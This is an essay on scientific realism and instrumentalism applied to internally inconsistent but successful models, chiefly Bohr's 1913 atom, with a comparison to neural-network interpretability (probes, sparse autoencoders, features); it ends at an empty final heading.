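# Realism and instrumentalism about inconsistent but successful models, from the Bohr atom to neural network features

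## What realists and instrumentalists disagree about

Scientific realism is the view that a theory's success is good reason to believe that its claims about unobserved things are at least approximately true. Instrumentalism is the view that a theory or model is a tool for prediction and control, and that its success gives no reason to believe in the things it posits. Philosophers usually debate the two views using theories that later evidence overturned. But some successful models have assumptions that contradict each other, so they cannot be wholly true, whatever later evidence shows. The standard example is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom. It combined classical mechanics with quantum rules that seem to contradict classical electrodynamics, and Bohr used it to calculate a ratio between the spectra of helium and hydrogen that matched measurement to five figures.

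A realist would like to conclude that Bohr got something right about atoms, but has to explain what, since the model as a whole cannot be true. An instrumentalist has no trouble with the contradiction, because a tool need not be true, but still has to account for the five figures. A similar dispute has come up over trained neural networks. Researchers posit units inside a network and predict its behaviour from them, but disagree about whether the units exist.

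### The positions

Hilary Putnam and Richard Boyd defended a strong form of realism in the 1970s. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* lists among this realism's commitments that to accept a theory is to believe it approximately true, and that science converges on a true account of the world. For example, in the early twentieth century Jean Perrin's experiments gave values for the weights and sizes of atoms that agreed with one another. Most physicists who had doubted atoms, and had talked about them because it was convenient, came to believe that they exist. Philosophers call this kind of belief an ontological commitment.

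Copernicus's 1543 book on the motions of the heavens opens with a clear early statement of instrumentalism. In an unsigned preface, the Lutheran theologian Andreas Osiander told readers that astronomers cannot reach the true causes of those motions, and that their hypotheses "need not be true nor even probable" so long as the calculations fit the observations. Psillos (2022), in *Re-inflating the Realism-Instrumentalism Controversy*, points out that realists also regard theories as useful instruments. Instrumentalists differ in holding that theories are *nothing but* instruments, either because nothing lies behind the appearances or because we have no means of finding out what does. They still talk of atoms and forces as a useful fiction, and Psillos finds a tension between keeping this talk and denying that it is about anything.

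In his constructive empiricism, from 1980, Bas van Fraassen reads claims about electrons literally and thinks they may well be true, but holds that accepting a theory means believing only its claims about observable things. He calls a theory empirically adequate if all those claims are true, including the ones nobody will ever check. Jupiter's moons count as observable because a person could travel close enough to see them unaided. No person could ever see an electron, so a constructive empiricist uses the theory of electrons and trusts what it predicts about instrument readings, but stays agnostic about the electrons. Critics ask why belief should stop at what people could see unaided, since we infer mice from droppings without seeing the mice, and the tracks in a cloud chamber look like the same sort of evidence for electrons.

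Other philosophers keep realism but restrict it. Selective realists, such as Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos, believe only the parts of a theory that were needed to derive its successful predictions. In Augustin Fresnel's optics of the early nineteenth century, for example, light was a wave in an elastic ether. A selective realist can say that Fresnel's calculations used the properties of waves, and that he included the ether only because everyone assumed a wave must have a medium. Structural realists believe the relations or equations that survive a change of theory, and they cite the same case. Fresnel's equations for the amplitude of reflected light reappear in James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory, which gives a different account of what is vibrating. Henri Poincaré argued in 1900 that the equations give us true relations between things whose nature we cannot know. John Worrall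 revived the idea in 1989, hoping, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* puts it, to have "the best of both worlds".

Entity realism bases belief in an entity on what experimenters can do with it. Ian Hacking, who defended this view in 1983, described physicists who sprayed electrons or positrons onto a small niobium ball to change its electric charge. He argued that people who can use electrons to produce effects elsewhere have reason to believe in electrons, even if physicists later revise or reject the theory of the electron.

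A realist about an inconsistent model can hold only a restricted position, believing just part of the model, because its assumptions cannot all be true. The realist must then say which part deserves belief and justify that choice without relying only on knowledge of how physics turned out.

### The no-miracles argument and the historical objection

Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, set out the reasoning of Putnam, Boyd and their allies in order to attack it. In a form close to his it runs:

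1. The theories of the mature sciences are successful: they explain a great deal and predict correctly.
2. If those theories are approximately true, and the things they posit exist, we should expect them to succeed.
3. If they are not, their success is an unbelievable coincidence.
4. So the theories are probably approximately true, and the things they posit probably exist.

This is an inference to the best explanation, so its conclusion does not follow deductively. Its strength depends on the third premise, which Laudan challenged with historical examples. He listed a dozen once-successful theories whose central terms, we now think, refer to nothing. Among them were the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the phlogiston theory of combustion, the caloric theory of heat and the optical ether. For every successful theory whose terms we now think refer, he wrote, one could find half a dozen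 successful theories whose terms do not.

Philosophers call this objection the pessimistic induction. The name fits its simplest form, in which the failure of most past theories makes the failure of present ones likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* finds two faults with that form. Nobody has said how to count theories, so the ratio of six to one has no clear basis. And the conclusion throws away all the evidence that present theories have and that, say, the humoral theory of medicine never had. Psillos has reconstructed the objection in a way that needs no count:

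1. Suppose that currently successful theories are approximately true.
2. Then many past theories were not, because they posited things and mechanisms that current theories exclude.
3. Those past theories were successful all the same.
4. So success is no sign of approximate truth, and the success of current theories gives no warrant for the supposition in line 1.

Realists say that success without truth would be too great a coincidence to believe, but Laudan argued that it has happened again and again. He also pointed to theories that posited something real and still did badly. The theory that continents move was unsuccessful for some thirty years, and many eighteenth-century chemists gave up atoms because atomic theory explained so little. So the second premise of the realist argument, that true theories can be expected to succeed, is also less secure than it looks. Laudan complained that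 realists had never defined "approximately true" well enough for anyone to tell whether it implies success, though he did not claim that truth and success are unconnected.

Realists have two serious replies. One is to raise the standard of success. Laudan counted a theory as successful if it had worked well in a variety of explanations, had some confirmed predictions and covered a broad range of things, and a theory can be adjusted after the fact to meet that standard. Realists can instead require novel predictions, which are much harder to produce. A novel prediction is of something that was unknown when the theory was built, or known but not used in building it. This requirement removes much of Laudan's list, but the problem remains because Timothy Lyons and Peter Vickers have since drawn up lists of false theories that led to more impressive predictions. Vickers's list has two entries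 from the old quantum theory, the atomic and radiation physics of about 1900 to 1925, which added quantum conditions to classical mechanics and electrodynamics. Bohr predicted the spectral lines of ionised helium, and Arnold Sommerfeld predicted the fine structure of hydrogen, the splitting of its lines into close groups.

The other reply, the selective one, rejects the step from "current theories are approximately true" to "past theories were not", because the parts of the old theories that produced their successes survive in the new ones. Kyle Stanford objected in 2006 that if we use present theory to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts produced its successes, the two are bound to match. Psillos answered that the old theory succeeded whether or not anything replaced it, so a historian can ask what produced the success before asking what survived. That seems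 right as a method, but we can only tell whether anyone has done it for a given theory by going through the derivation.

Magnus and Callender, in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, suggest that both sides ignore the base rate, which here is the proportion of candidate theories that are approximately true. Suppose that one candidate in a hundred is approximately true, that every true one succeeds, and that one false one in twenty succeeds by luck. Success is then rare among false theories, as realists insist, yet about 83 per cent of successful theories are false. If half of the candidates are true, that figure falls to about 5 per cent. Nobody knows the proportion for science as a whole, so arguments about science as a whole make no progress, which is a further reason to examine individual derivations.

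### Four kinds of inconsistency

The historical objection is about theories that contradict their successors. Saatsi (2014), in *Inconsistency and scientific realism*, counts this as one of at least four kinds of inconsistency in science that antirealists have used against realism.

Old theories are often inconsistent with new ones, as caloric theory is with the modern theory of heat. Quantum theory and general relativity, the best current theories of matter and of gravity, are inconsistent with each other. In fields such as fluid dynamics, scientists work with several incompatible models because each simplifies in its own way. Some theories and models are also internally inconsistent, because their assumptions cannot all be true.

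These are different problems for a realist. When an old theory contradicts a new one, the realist can side with the new one and look for what the old one got right. When quantum theory conflicts with general relativity, the realist has no newer theory to side with, and usually hopes that a future theory will correct one or both. People who model fluids mostly know which of their simplifications are false, at least when their models differ only in what they leave out. The problem is harder when two models ascribe different natures to the same object and both succeed. Such models are jointly inconsistent, meaning that they cannot both be true of the object, though each may be consistent on its own.

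Unlike the rest, an internal contradiction shows that something in a model is false without a second theory or any history. Laudan could count phlogiston theory as false only because chemists had dropped it, and a realist can always reply that the present theory will not be dropped. Critics can point out a contradiction while the model is still yielding predictions. But the contradiction does not show *which* assumption is false. Saatsi's intuitive first answer for the realist is that the contradiction may lie in the false parts of the model while the success comes from the true ones. He immediately adds that realists must explain how to tell the parts apart.

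### Why everything follows from a contradiction

Contradiction brings a second difficulty, which concerns logic and has nothing to do with truth in the world. In classical logic a set of contradictory assumptions implies every sentence whatever. Saatsi has a toy example that makes this easy to see. Light travels along a stick and back, its speed is 1, and someone assumes all of the following: the stick keeps a constant length; it is 0.99999 units long while the light travels out; it is 1.00001 units long while the light travels back. Let P be the sentence "the stick keeps a constant length". The two figures for the length imply that P is false. Let Q be any sentence at all, for instance "the round trip takes 700 units of time". Then:

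1. P and not-P. (Both follow from the assumptions.)
2. P or Q. (This follows from P, since an "or" sentence is true if either side is.)
3. Q. (Line 1 also gives not-P, which rules out the left side of line 2, so the right side must hold.)

The same three lines prove that the trip takes 701 units, or any other claim. Logicians call this explosion. It seems to make a contradictory model worthless for prediction, because its assumptions imply every incorrect answer as well as the correct one.

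Yet anyone who does the sum will get 1.99998, 2 or 2.00002, depending on which lengths they use, all close to the true value of 2. Scientists who work with inconsistent models likewise derive particular results and not others, and explosion doesn't explain how they choose. Some philosophers conclude that describing this reasoning requires a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Others keep classical logic and examine the content of the assumptions to see which claims went into each calculation. Saatsi, who is in the second group, explains the success of an inconsistent model using a consistent one that attributes less to the world.

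Inconsistency is a problem for instrumentalists as well as realists. Even if a model is only a tool for making predictions, classical logic allows any prediction to be derived from inconsistent assumptions. Instrumentalists still have to explain why physicists all derived the same predictions.

### Neural networks as a second case

A neural network is a computer program made of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function and passes the outcome to the next layer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time, over millions or billions of examples, until the outputs suit the task. A language model is first trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Engineers choose the training procedure but do not write the rules that the network ends up with,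 so researchers have to study the trained network to find out what it has learned.

An activation is the list of numbers (a vector) that a layer computes for a given input. Researchers can print every number in it, so activations are not hidden the way electrons are, but it is hard to divide the list into meaningful parts. Single neurons are poor candidates because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains, one neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that people see as unrelated.

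A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain information about the property. Millière and Buckner (2026) stress in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that this is only a correlation, since the network may not use the information.

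A feature is a proposed unit of the network's internal representation, often a direction in the space of activations. In that case, the further an activation extends in that direction, the more of the feature it contains. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the feature changes the related behaviour. They warn that even a feature that meets this requirement may be one of several structures that represent the same concept. For example, researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but it may be only part of how the model represents refusal.

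A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train to reconstruct another network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set, called a dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is called a latent and is a candidate feature. The autoencoder learns these directions without researchers choosing a property in advance, as they must for a probe. Researchers name the latents afterwards by looking at the inputs on which they are active.

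Researchers test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing an activation during a run and seeing how the output changes. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which erasing information about grammatical number from a model's activations damaged its ability to match verbs to subjects. The experiment showed that the model used this information, which a probe alone could not have established.

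Like models in physics, these tools can all succeed while it remains unclear what their success is evidence of. An autoencoder may reconstruct the activations well, and a direction may steer the output, but another researcher may do as well with a different set of directions.

### What a feature is a feature of

People who call a feature real may be making any of three claims. Suppose a network has learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and the hospital with the sickest patients happens to put a metal marker on its films. Researchers find a latent that is active on most pneumonia images and on few others.

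They may mean that the network computes with the latent, so that later layers use it and the diagnosis depends on it. The natural test is to remove the latent's direction from the activations. If the diagnoses don't change, that is evidence against the claim.

They may instead mean that the latent corresponds to a regularity in the training data, in this case that the marker and the diagnosis occur together. An autoencoder could learn this regularity just because the images, and therefore the activations, vary that way, even if no later part of the network uses it. The evidence for this claim comes from the data and from retraining on data without the regularity. Millière and Buckner report a similar experiment on grammar, in which models trained only on text where the subject and verb are adjacent still got agreement right when many words separated them. A rule about neighbouring words would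 not explain this result.

The most ambitious claim is that the latent corresponds to a property of the outside world, in this case inflamed lungs. To support it, the researchers need new patients from hospitals that use no markers, and an independent diagnosis to compare the latent with.

None of these claims implies the others. If the network relies on the marker, the latent is a working unit of the network and reflects a real pattern in the films, but it corresponds to nothing in the patients' lungs. A latent could also closely track the state of the lungs but play no part in the diagnosis. A doctor might find such a latent a very good instrument, though it would reveal nothing about how the network reaches its answer.

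The claim about computation most resembles a physicist's claim about atoms. The network is the object under study, like the atom, and the dictionary of latents is the model of it, like Bohr's orbits. Someone can be a realist about features in this sense and still think that the network represents almost everything outside it inaccurately.

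## The Bohr atom: what it predicted and whether it contradicted itself

In 1911 Ernest Rutherford proposed that an atom has a small, heavy, positively charged nucleus with much lighter, negatively charged electrons circling it. This explained why some alpha particles bounce off thin metal sheets at large angles. But under classical electrodynamics, any charge that changes speed or direction gives off radiation. A circling electron should therefore lose energy and spiral into the nucleus, emitting light over a continuous range of frequencies. Real atoms are stable, and a glowing gas emits light only at certain sharp frequencies, its spectral lines.

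In the 1880s Johann Balmer found a formula for the visible lines of hydrogen. In terms of the frequency ν of the light, it is

ν = R (1/2² − 1/n²), with n = 3, 4, 5 and so on.

R is the Rydberg constant, which spectroscopists had measured as 3.290 × 10¹⁵ per second. Nobody knew why the formula held.

Bohr began working on Rutherford's atom because of its instability, and turned to its spectrum only later. Hendry (1995), in *Realism, History and the Quantum Theory*, traces his thinking through letters and drafts. In the summer of 1912, Bohr proposed in a memorandum to Rutherford that in any stable ring of electrons the kinetic energy has a fixed ratio to the frequency of revolution. The memorandum does not mention emission spectra, and at the end of January 1913 Bohr told Rutherford that he was still not trying to calculate the visible lines. He then came across Balmer's formula, and by early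 March he had sent Rutherford a draft of the first part of Bohr (1913), *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*.

### The postulates

Ghins (2012), in *Bohr's Modelling of the Atom*, quotes two main assumptions from Bohr's paper. The first is that an electron in an atom has certain stationary states, and that ordinary mechanics describes its motion within these states but not its passage between them. The second is that during such a passage the atom gives off radiation of a single frequency, whose energy follows Max Planck's rule that radiation of frequency ν comes in packets, or quanta, of energy hν, where h is a constant of nature. It follows that an electron does not radiate while it stays in a stationary state, even though electrodynamics implies that circling charges radiate.

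Bohr added two special assumptions to settle which states are possible. He considered a free electron that a nucleus captures. He supposed that the electron gives off a whole number n of quanta as it settles into its orbit, with a different n for each stationary state, and that their frequency is half the frequency ω at which the electron finally revolves. Bohr gave little reason for the half. Hendry's guess is that he was taking an average, since the electron's frequency of revolution is zero when it is far away and ω when it has settled. If W is the energy the electron has lost, the two special assumptions amount to

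W = nhω/2.

### Deriving the energy levels and the Rydberg constant

In the Bohr model, an electron of mass m and charge e moves in a circle of radius r around a nucleus of charge Ze, where Z is 1 for hydrogen. We assume for now that the nucleus stays still.

1. Coulomb's law gives the electrical attraction, which keeps the electron on its circle: Ze²/r² = mv²/r.
2. The kinetic energy is therefore Ze²/2r, and the potential energy is −Ze²/r. The energy needed to pull the electron free is W = Ze²/2r.
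3. The electron makes ω = v/2πr revolutions a second. Rewriting r and v in terms of W gives ω = √(2W³/m) / (πZe²).
4. Up to this point the physics is classical, and W can have any value. Bohr's condition W = nhω/2 now restricts it. Putting in ω from line 3 and solving for W gives Wₙ = 2π²mZ²e⁴ / (n²h²).
5. When the electron drops from state n′ to a lower state n, the difference in energy leaves as one quantum hν. So ν = (2π²mZ²e⁴/h³)(1/n² − 1/n′²).

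With Z = 1 and n = 2, line 5 becomes Balmer's formula, and the Rydberg constant is R = 2π²me⁴/h³. Lines 2 and 4 also give the radius of each orbit, n²h²/(4π²mZe²). For the lowest orbit of hydrogen, the radius is about 0.05 nanometres, which is the right size for an atom.

Bohr saw a problem with his condition. An electron that loses energy also changes its frequency of revolution, so it could not emit several quanta one after another at the same frequency. He had raised this objection to a rival theory by John Nicholson, but it also applied to his own special assumptions, so later in the same paper he obtained the condition in another way.

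This time he wrote W = f(n)hω and left the function f open. Repeating the steps above and comparing the result with Balmer's formula shows that f(n) must be cn, where c is a constant. To find c, Bohr considered very large orbits, where neighbouring orbits have almost the same frequency of revolution. He argued that ordinary electrodynamics should correctly predict here that the light has the same frequency as the revolving electron. For a drop from state N to state N − 1, the ratio of the light's frequency to the electron's approaches 2c as N grows. The two frequencies agree only if c = ½, which gives W = nhω/2 again. Physicists later named this kind of reasoning the correspondence principle, and this is an early use of it.

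The two accounts use the same equation but interpret it differently. In the account based on Planck, the captured electron gives off n quanta of frequency ω/2, whereas in the account based on Balmer it gives off one quantum of frequency nω/2. Hendry calls the two accounts incompatible, and Bohr used only the one-quantum account afterwards. Bohr also noted that for circular orbits the condition is equivalent to requiring that the electron's angular momentum be a whole multiple of h/2π, which is where many textbooks start.

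### How close the number was

Bohr's calculated value for the Rydberg constant, R, was 3.1 × 10¹⁵, about 6 per cent below the measured 3.290 × 10¹⁵. Hendry reports that the difference lay within the experimental uncertainty of e, m and h. The formula magnifies errors in e and h. A value for e that is 1 per cent too low makes R about 4 per cent too low, and a 1 per cent error in h changes R by about 3 per cent.

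Vickers (2012), in *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?*, cites the historians John Heilbron and Thomas Kuhn for a much closer agreement in 1913, within one per cent. That figure probably uses better values for the constants than Bohr's first paper did. Later measurements also support the formula. In a comparison Vickers quotes, which uses more recent constants and corrects for the mass of the nucleus, the calculated and measured values differ by three parts in 100,000. The original 6 per cent discrepancy therefore came from the values Bohr used for the constants.

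How impressive was it to get R right? In 1910 Arthur Haas had derived 16π²me⁴/h³, eight times Bohr's value, from a different model of the atom. Hendry cites E. T. Whittaker's remark that me⁴/h³ is the only product of powers of m, e and h that has the dimensions of R. Anyone who expected R to depend only on those constants would therefore arrive at me⁴/h³, even without a good model, and would have only the numerical factor left to find. Bohr got the correct factor, 2π². Albert Einstein did not think this was luck, and Vickers quotes him as saying that "there must be something behind it."

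### Ionised helium

The result that persuaded most physicists concerned a helium atom that has lost one of its two electrons. Such an atom resembles hydrogen except that Z is 2. Because the formula contains Z squared, Bohr's theory gives it a constant four times as large as hydrogen's.

Some puzzling lines fitted this. Edward Pickering had found them in the light of the star ζ Puppis, and Johannes Rydberg had assigned them to hydrogen in 1896. In 1912 Alfred Fowler produced lines of the same kind in a tube containing hydrogen and helium. On Bohr's formula for hydrogen, no such lines should exist. Bohr replied that they came from ionised helium. It is easy to see how the confusion could arise, because for drops to the state n = 4 the helium formula is

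ν = 4R (1/4² − 1/n′²) = R (1/2² − 1/(n′/2)²).

This is Balmer's formula with half-integers allowed. When n′ is even, the line falls almost exactly on a Balmer line, and when n′ is odd, it falls between two of them, as if hydrogen had extra lines. Evans, another experimenter, supported Bohr by producing the lines in a tube containing only helium and chlorine.

Fowler objected that the measured wavelengths still did not fit. The discrepancy was only a few parts in ten thousand, but it was larger than the experimental error. Bohr answered that the calculation had treated the nucleus as infinitely heavy. A real nucleus moves a little, because it and the electron both circle their common centre of mass. To allow for this, one replaces the electron's mass m by the reduced mass

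μ = mM/(m + M) = m/(1 + m/M),

where M is the mass of the nucleus. The correction is larger for hydrogen, whose nucleus is lighter. With present values for the masses, a hydrogen nucleus weighs about 1,836 times as much as an electron and a helium nucleus about 7,294 times as much. The ratio of the helium constant to the hydrogen constant is therefore

4 × (1 + 1/1836) / (1 + 1/7294) = 4.00163.

Vickers quotes Bohr's biographer Abraham Pais, who wrote that theory and experiment agreed to five significant figures, and that nobody had achieved anything like it in spectroscopy before. For this ratio, agreement to five figures means a measured value of 4.0016. Fowler withdrew his objection. When Einstein heard of the result, he said, "The theory of Bohr must then be right."

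Bohr had not invented the correction to rescue his theory. Physicists knew that nuclei have finite mass, and astronomers already allowed for the sun's motion when calculating planetary orbits. Hendry points out that Bohr or someone else would eventually have made the correction, whatever Fowler had measured.

Still, the agreement to five figures is evidence for less than Einstein's remark suggests. Bohr could predict the ratio that precisely, although his value for R was 6 per cent out, because e and h cancel when one constant is divided by the other. The ratio tests how the constant depends on the masses of the electron and nucleus and on the nuclear charge. Whittaker's point about dimensions applies here too. If the frequencies of any one-electron atom depend only on h, the reduced mass and the strength of the electrical attraction, and follow the same pattern of whole numbers, the ratio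 must be 4.00163, whether or not there are orbits. The measurement is strong evidence that the lines belong to helium and that the nucleus moves, but it does not show that electrons circle the nucleus in Bohr's orbits.

### Which of these successes were novel

The Balmer formula was not a novel prediction, because Bohr used it in building the theory. In the derivation from Planck's rule, only the success of the result justified the factor of one half, as the philosopher John Norton observes in a passage Vickers quotes. In the derivation Bohr preferred, Balmer's formula is a premise. The published theory sets the ratio of kinetic energy to frequency in the lowest state at 0.5h, but historians have estimated from the 1912 memorandum and Bohr's sources that he was earlier working with something like 0.6h or 0.4h. He settled on 0.5h only after seeing Balmer's formula.

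The numerical value of the Rydberg constant, R, is more plausibly a prediction. The argument from large orbits fixes c without using the measured value of R, so Bohr could have obtained a number that disagreed with experiment.

Bohr's formula also implied other series of hydrogen lines, for drops to n = 1, 4 and 5. Theodore Lyman observed the first of them in 1914, and Frederick Brackett and August Pfund found the other two in 1922 and 1924. Nobody had seen these lines in 1913, so the predictions were novel in the most obvious sense. But anyone who replaced the 2 in Balmer's formula with another whole number would have predicted them too, without any model of the atom. So the lines support the formula more than they support Bohr's explanation of it.

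The helium result is the model's best predictive success. Bohr built the model to fit hydrogen. To apply it to helium, he changed the charge of the nucleus and then its mass. Both values came from outside spectroscopy, so he had no free parameter to adjust. Vickers counts the result as novel both for the lines that astronomers had already seen and for those that experimenters found later. He also mentions a prediction from the reduced-mass formula that nobody noticed at the time, that hydrogen with a nucleus of twice the usual mass has slightly shifted lines. This form of hydrogen, deuterium, was discovered in 1932.

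Realists therefore cannot dismiss Bohr's success as the result of fitting a theory to known facts. Einstein later wrote that Bohr's success on such an "insecure and contradictory foundation" had seemed to him "like a miracle", and still did. The no-miracles argument treats a theory's success as a sign that it is true, but Einstein found this success miraculous because he thought the theory's assumptions could not all be true.

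### Three alleged contradictions

The philosopher Imre Lakatos made Bohr's atom the standard example of an inconsistent theory in 1970. He thought philosophers should judge research programmes rather than single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share core claims, together with a plan for improving them. It is progressive if new versions keep making new predictions and some of them come true. Lakatos called Bohr's "a research programme progressing on inconsistent foundations". He concluded that scientists who find a contradiction may reasonably quarantine it for a time and carry on, but not for good, since science aims at truth. Paul Feyerabend, who thought science has no fixed rules, answered that this was like calling a thief honest because he openly declares his thefts.

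Neither of them identified exactly which claims contradict each other. Vickers, in *Theory Flexibility and Inconsistency in Science*, finds three candidates in the literature.

Bohr's model leaves quantum jumps undescribed, which makes it incomplete but not inconsistent. The alleged conflict is with Newton's mechanics, in which a body moves along a continuous path, whereas Bohr's electron gets from one orbit to another although the orbits in between are not possible stationary states. Bohr said only that ordinary mechanics does not describe the passage. Muller (2014), in *The slaying of the iMongers*, a review of Vickers's 2013 book on inconsistency in science, points out that Bohr never claimed the electron's path has a gap in it. His account allows that the electron might jump as athletes do, quickly and smoothly.

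Most of the discussion has been about the electron that circles without radiating. Newton da Costa and Steven French, who have argued for using non-classical logic to describe such theories, call this "the central inconsistency". It takes three claims to produce it:

1. Electrons in stationary states are accelerating charges.
2. Electrons in stationary states do not radiate.
3. All accelerating charges radiate.

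These three claims cannot all be true. Bohr asserted the first two, and the third is a law of classical electrodynamics. The dispute is about whether the third belongs to Bohr's theory.

In 1990, Bryson Brown described the remaining candidate for a contradiction. Physicists treated the light from an atom as a classical wave, but their account of how the atom emits and absorbs light contradicted classical electrodynamics. After calculating a frequency from Bohr's rules, they needed classical optics to work out what the light would do in a spectroscope, because they had no other theory that could do this.

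### The case for consistency

Thomas Bartelborth argued in 1989 that Bohr needed nothing from electrodynamics except the concept of electric charge and Coulomb's law. Coulomb's law does not imply that circling charges radiate, so on this view the third claim is not part of Bohr's theory. Hendry similarly argues that Lakatos wrote as if Bohr had added quantum rules to the whole of Maxwell's electromagnetic theory. That combination would be contradictory, but Bohr expressly refused to apply the whole of Maxwell's theory to electrons in stationary states. In 1995 Hinne Hettema also denied that the theory was inconsistent. Some physicists of the time described the theory similarly. In 1917 Robert Millikan wrote that Bohr's assumption appears to conflict with "ordinary electromagnetic theory", which suggests that he regarded that theory as separate from Bohr's.

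Hendry adds a historical argument. If anyone had proved Bohr's theory contradictory, the spectral lines would have been no evidence for it, because of explosion. Logicians had been well aware of such problems since Bertrand Russell found a paradox in the foundations of mathematics. Hendry concedes that the argument is weak, because it assumes physicists cared about contradictions as much as logicians did.

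Hendry does think something was wrong with Bohr's theory. Its equations came from two incompatible pictures of the world, the continuous mechanics of the solar system and the discrete energies of Planck and Einstein. The equations are logically consistent, since they can all be satisfied at once, but no physical picture available in 1913 made sense of them all. Lakatos called this weak inconsistency, which disappears if one is willing to give the terms an unintended meaning. In Hendry's view, the fault depended on what else physicists believed at the time, and a new background theory could remove it.

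Ghins draws a related distinction between internal and external inconsistency. Bohr's theory contradicts electrodynamics, but that inconsistency is external because it is between two theories. Ghins judges internal consistency by the theory's equations rather than by Bohr's statements in ordinary language. The formula for the energy levels in line 4 of the derivation contains neither the radius of the orbit nor the frequency of revolution, and nobody has derived a contradiction from equations of this kind. He concludes that the burden of proof is on those who allege one.

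This is a good defence of the equations, but it leaves open whether Bohr's account of them was consistent, which also matters to a realist. Ghins answers that the realist should believe in those properties that several independent experimental methods can measure with matching results. Physicists could measure the mass and charge of electrons without using spectra, but they had no way to follow an electron around its orbit. So the realist should believe that electrons have mass, charge and energy, and withhold belief about orbits. This test does not require knowledge of later discoveries, though someone in 1913 could not have been sure that no method of following the orbits would be found.

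Bohr needed only Coulomb's law for the five numbered steps, but in his preferred derivation he used electrodynamics again, to equate the frequency of the light with the frequency of revolution in very large orbits. A defender can reply that he assumed only this one consequence of electrodynamics, and only for large orbits, which does not imply that an electron in a small orbit radiates. The reply works, but it makes the theory's consistency depend on exactly which consequences of electrodynamics one includes.

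The 1913 paper also contains a plain conflict that none of the three candidates covers. It gives two accounts of how a captured electron radiates, one in which it emits n quanta of frequency ω/2 and another in which it emits a single quantum of frequency nω/2. Both can be true only in the lowest state, where n is 1. Anyone who counts both accounts as parts of Bohr's theory must call the theory inconsistent, but hardly anyone would count both, since Bohr himself rejected one in favour of the other.

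### Setting aside the word "theory"

Vickers thinks such disputes continue because people use the name "Bohr's theory" for different sets of claims, and there may be no fact about which set is the right one. He compares this to asking whether water is an acid. Chemists have several good definitions of an acid, and water meets only some of them. Likewise, Bohr's theory is inconsistent if the name covers all of electrodynamics, but may be consistent if it covers only Coulomb's law. Vickers accepts either use of the name, but would rather ask which propositions conflict, what scientists used them for, and whether anyone believed them all.

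Bangu (2014), in a review of Vickers's 2013 book *Understanding Inconsistent Science*, reports that Vickers calls this approach theory eliminativism. The approach requires a scientific and historical reason for grouping propositions, beyond the fact that they clash, and one must be able to name important scientists who were committed to them.

Physicists noticed at once that the non-radiating electrons in Bohr's atom conflict with electrodynamics. According to Vickers, those who seriously believed the new quantum assumptions came to regard electrodynamics as only an approximation to some theory that nobody had found yet. James Jeans wrote in 1924 that the complete system of dynamics to which the quantum theory belonged was still undiscovered. So physicists used the conflicting claims together but did not believe them all. Vickers thinks this also explains why they could work with the claims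 safely, since they treated each result with some suspicion.

This distinction between use and belief matters more to the realism debate than whether electrodynamics counts as part of Bohr's theory. A realist wants to know which claims the success gives us reason to believe, and the answer is the same either way. But the distinction does not by itself favour the realist. If physicists used electrodynamics to get a successful prediction while thinking it only approximately true, the realist still has to show that it was accurate enough, where they used it, to explain the success.

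Muller accepts most of Vickers's case studies but rejects the method. He thinks the question of consistency has a straightforward answer and Bohr's theory was "definitely not inconsistent". A new theory that succeeds where an accepted one fails must contradict the accepted one somewhere, so we should expect Bohr's theory to clash with electrodynamics. He asks whether, if we drop the word "theory" to avoid confusion, we should also drop "truth", "value" and "reality", which people misunderstand just as often. He thinks a careful writer can use "theory" without being misled by it.

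Muller also thinks Vickers is too permissive in one case. The philosopher Mathias Frisch argued that classical electrodynamics is inconsistent, using a version of the law of electric and magnetic force that leaves out the effect of a charge's own field on that charge. Vickers allows that "classical electrodynamics" can reasonably mean a theory with either this version of the law or the full one. Muller, who took part in the dispute, replies that the shorter version makes no sense as a claim about the world, because a charge cannot respond to every field except its own. Physicists leave this effect out because it is tiny, and they know that it is not zero. I take this to be an objection to one grouping of claims rather than to the method, since physicists who neglect a quantity are not committed to its being zero.

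### A contradiction after 1917

Vickers (2008) concludes in *Bohr's Theory of the Atom* that the theory became inconsistent only after 1917, when the addition of the quantum adiabatic principle produced a contradiction. Under this principle, which came from Paul Ehrenfest, an allowed state of an atom turns into another allowed state if the conditions around the atom, such as the strength of a field, change slowly and smoothly.

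In 1926 Wolfgang Pauli showed that this principle conflicts with a rule physicists used to interpret spectra. The rule excluded the value zero for Sommerfeld's magnetic quantum number, one of the numbers that label an electron's orbit, because an electron with that value would swing back and forth through the nucleus. If a slow change can carry an allowed orbit into one of these excluded orbits, the principle implies that the resulting orbit is possible and the rule implies that it is not. Both claims come from within atomic physics, so nobody can remove the contradiction by assigning one of them to classical electrodynamics.

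Reviewers of Vickers's book disagree about how much this matters. Bangu calls it the clearest real inconsistency in the book, and counts only one other. Muller accepts that there was a conflict but thinks physicists could easily have removed it by restricting the adiabatic principle to changes that never pass through an impossible value. They already accepted similar restrictions on other quantum numbers. They never needed to add this one, because the new quantum mechanics replaced the old theory at about the same time. In another essay review, *Peter Vickers*, Brown (2015) takes the book to conclude that none of its examples is a real case of inconsistency, and calls this "rather deflating". Muller quotes a weaker conclusion from the book, that many of the alleged cases are not sensibly described as inconsistent and that most of the others are unimportant.

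Pauli's contradiction cannot explain, or cast doubt on, the successes that impressed Einstein, because they came before the adiabatic principle became part of the theory. Bohr calculated the helium ratio in 1913, and Sommerfeld derived the fine structure of hydrogen in 1916. At that time, the theory conflicted with classical electrodynamics, parts of which they were still using.

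## How contradictory assumptions can give definite predictions

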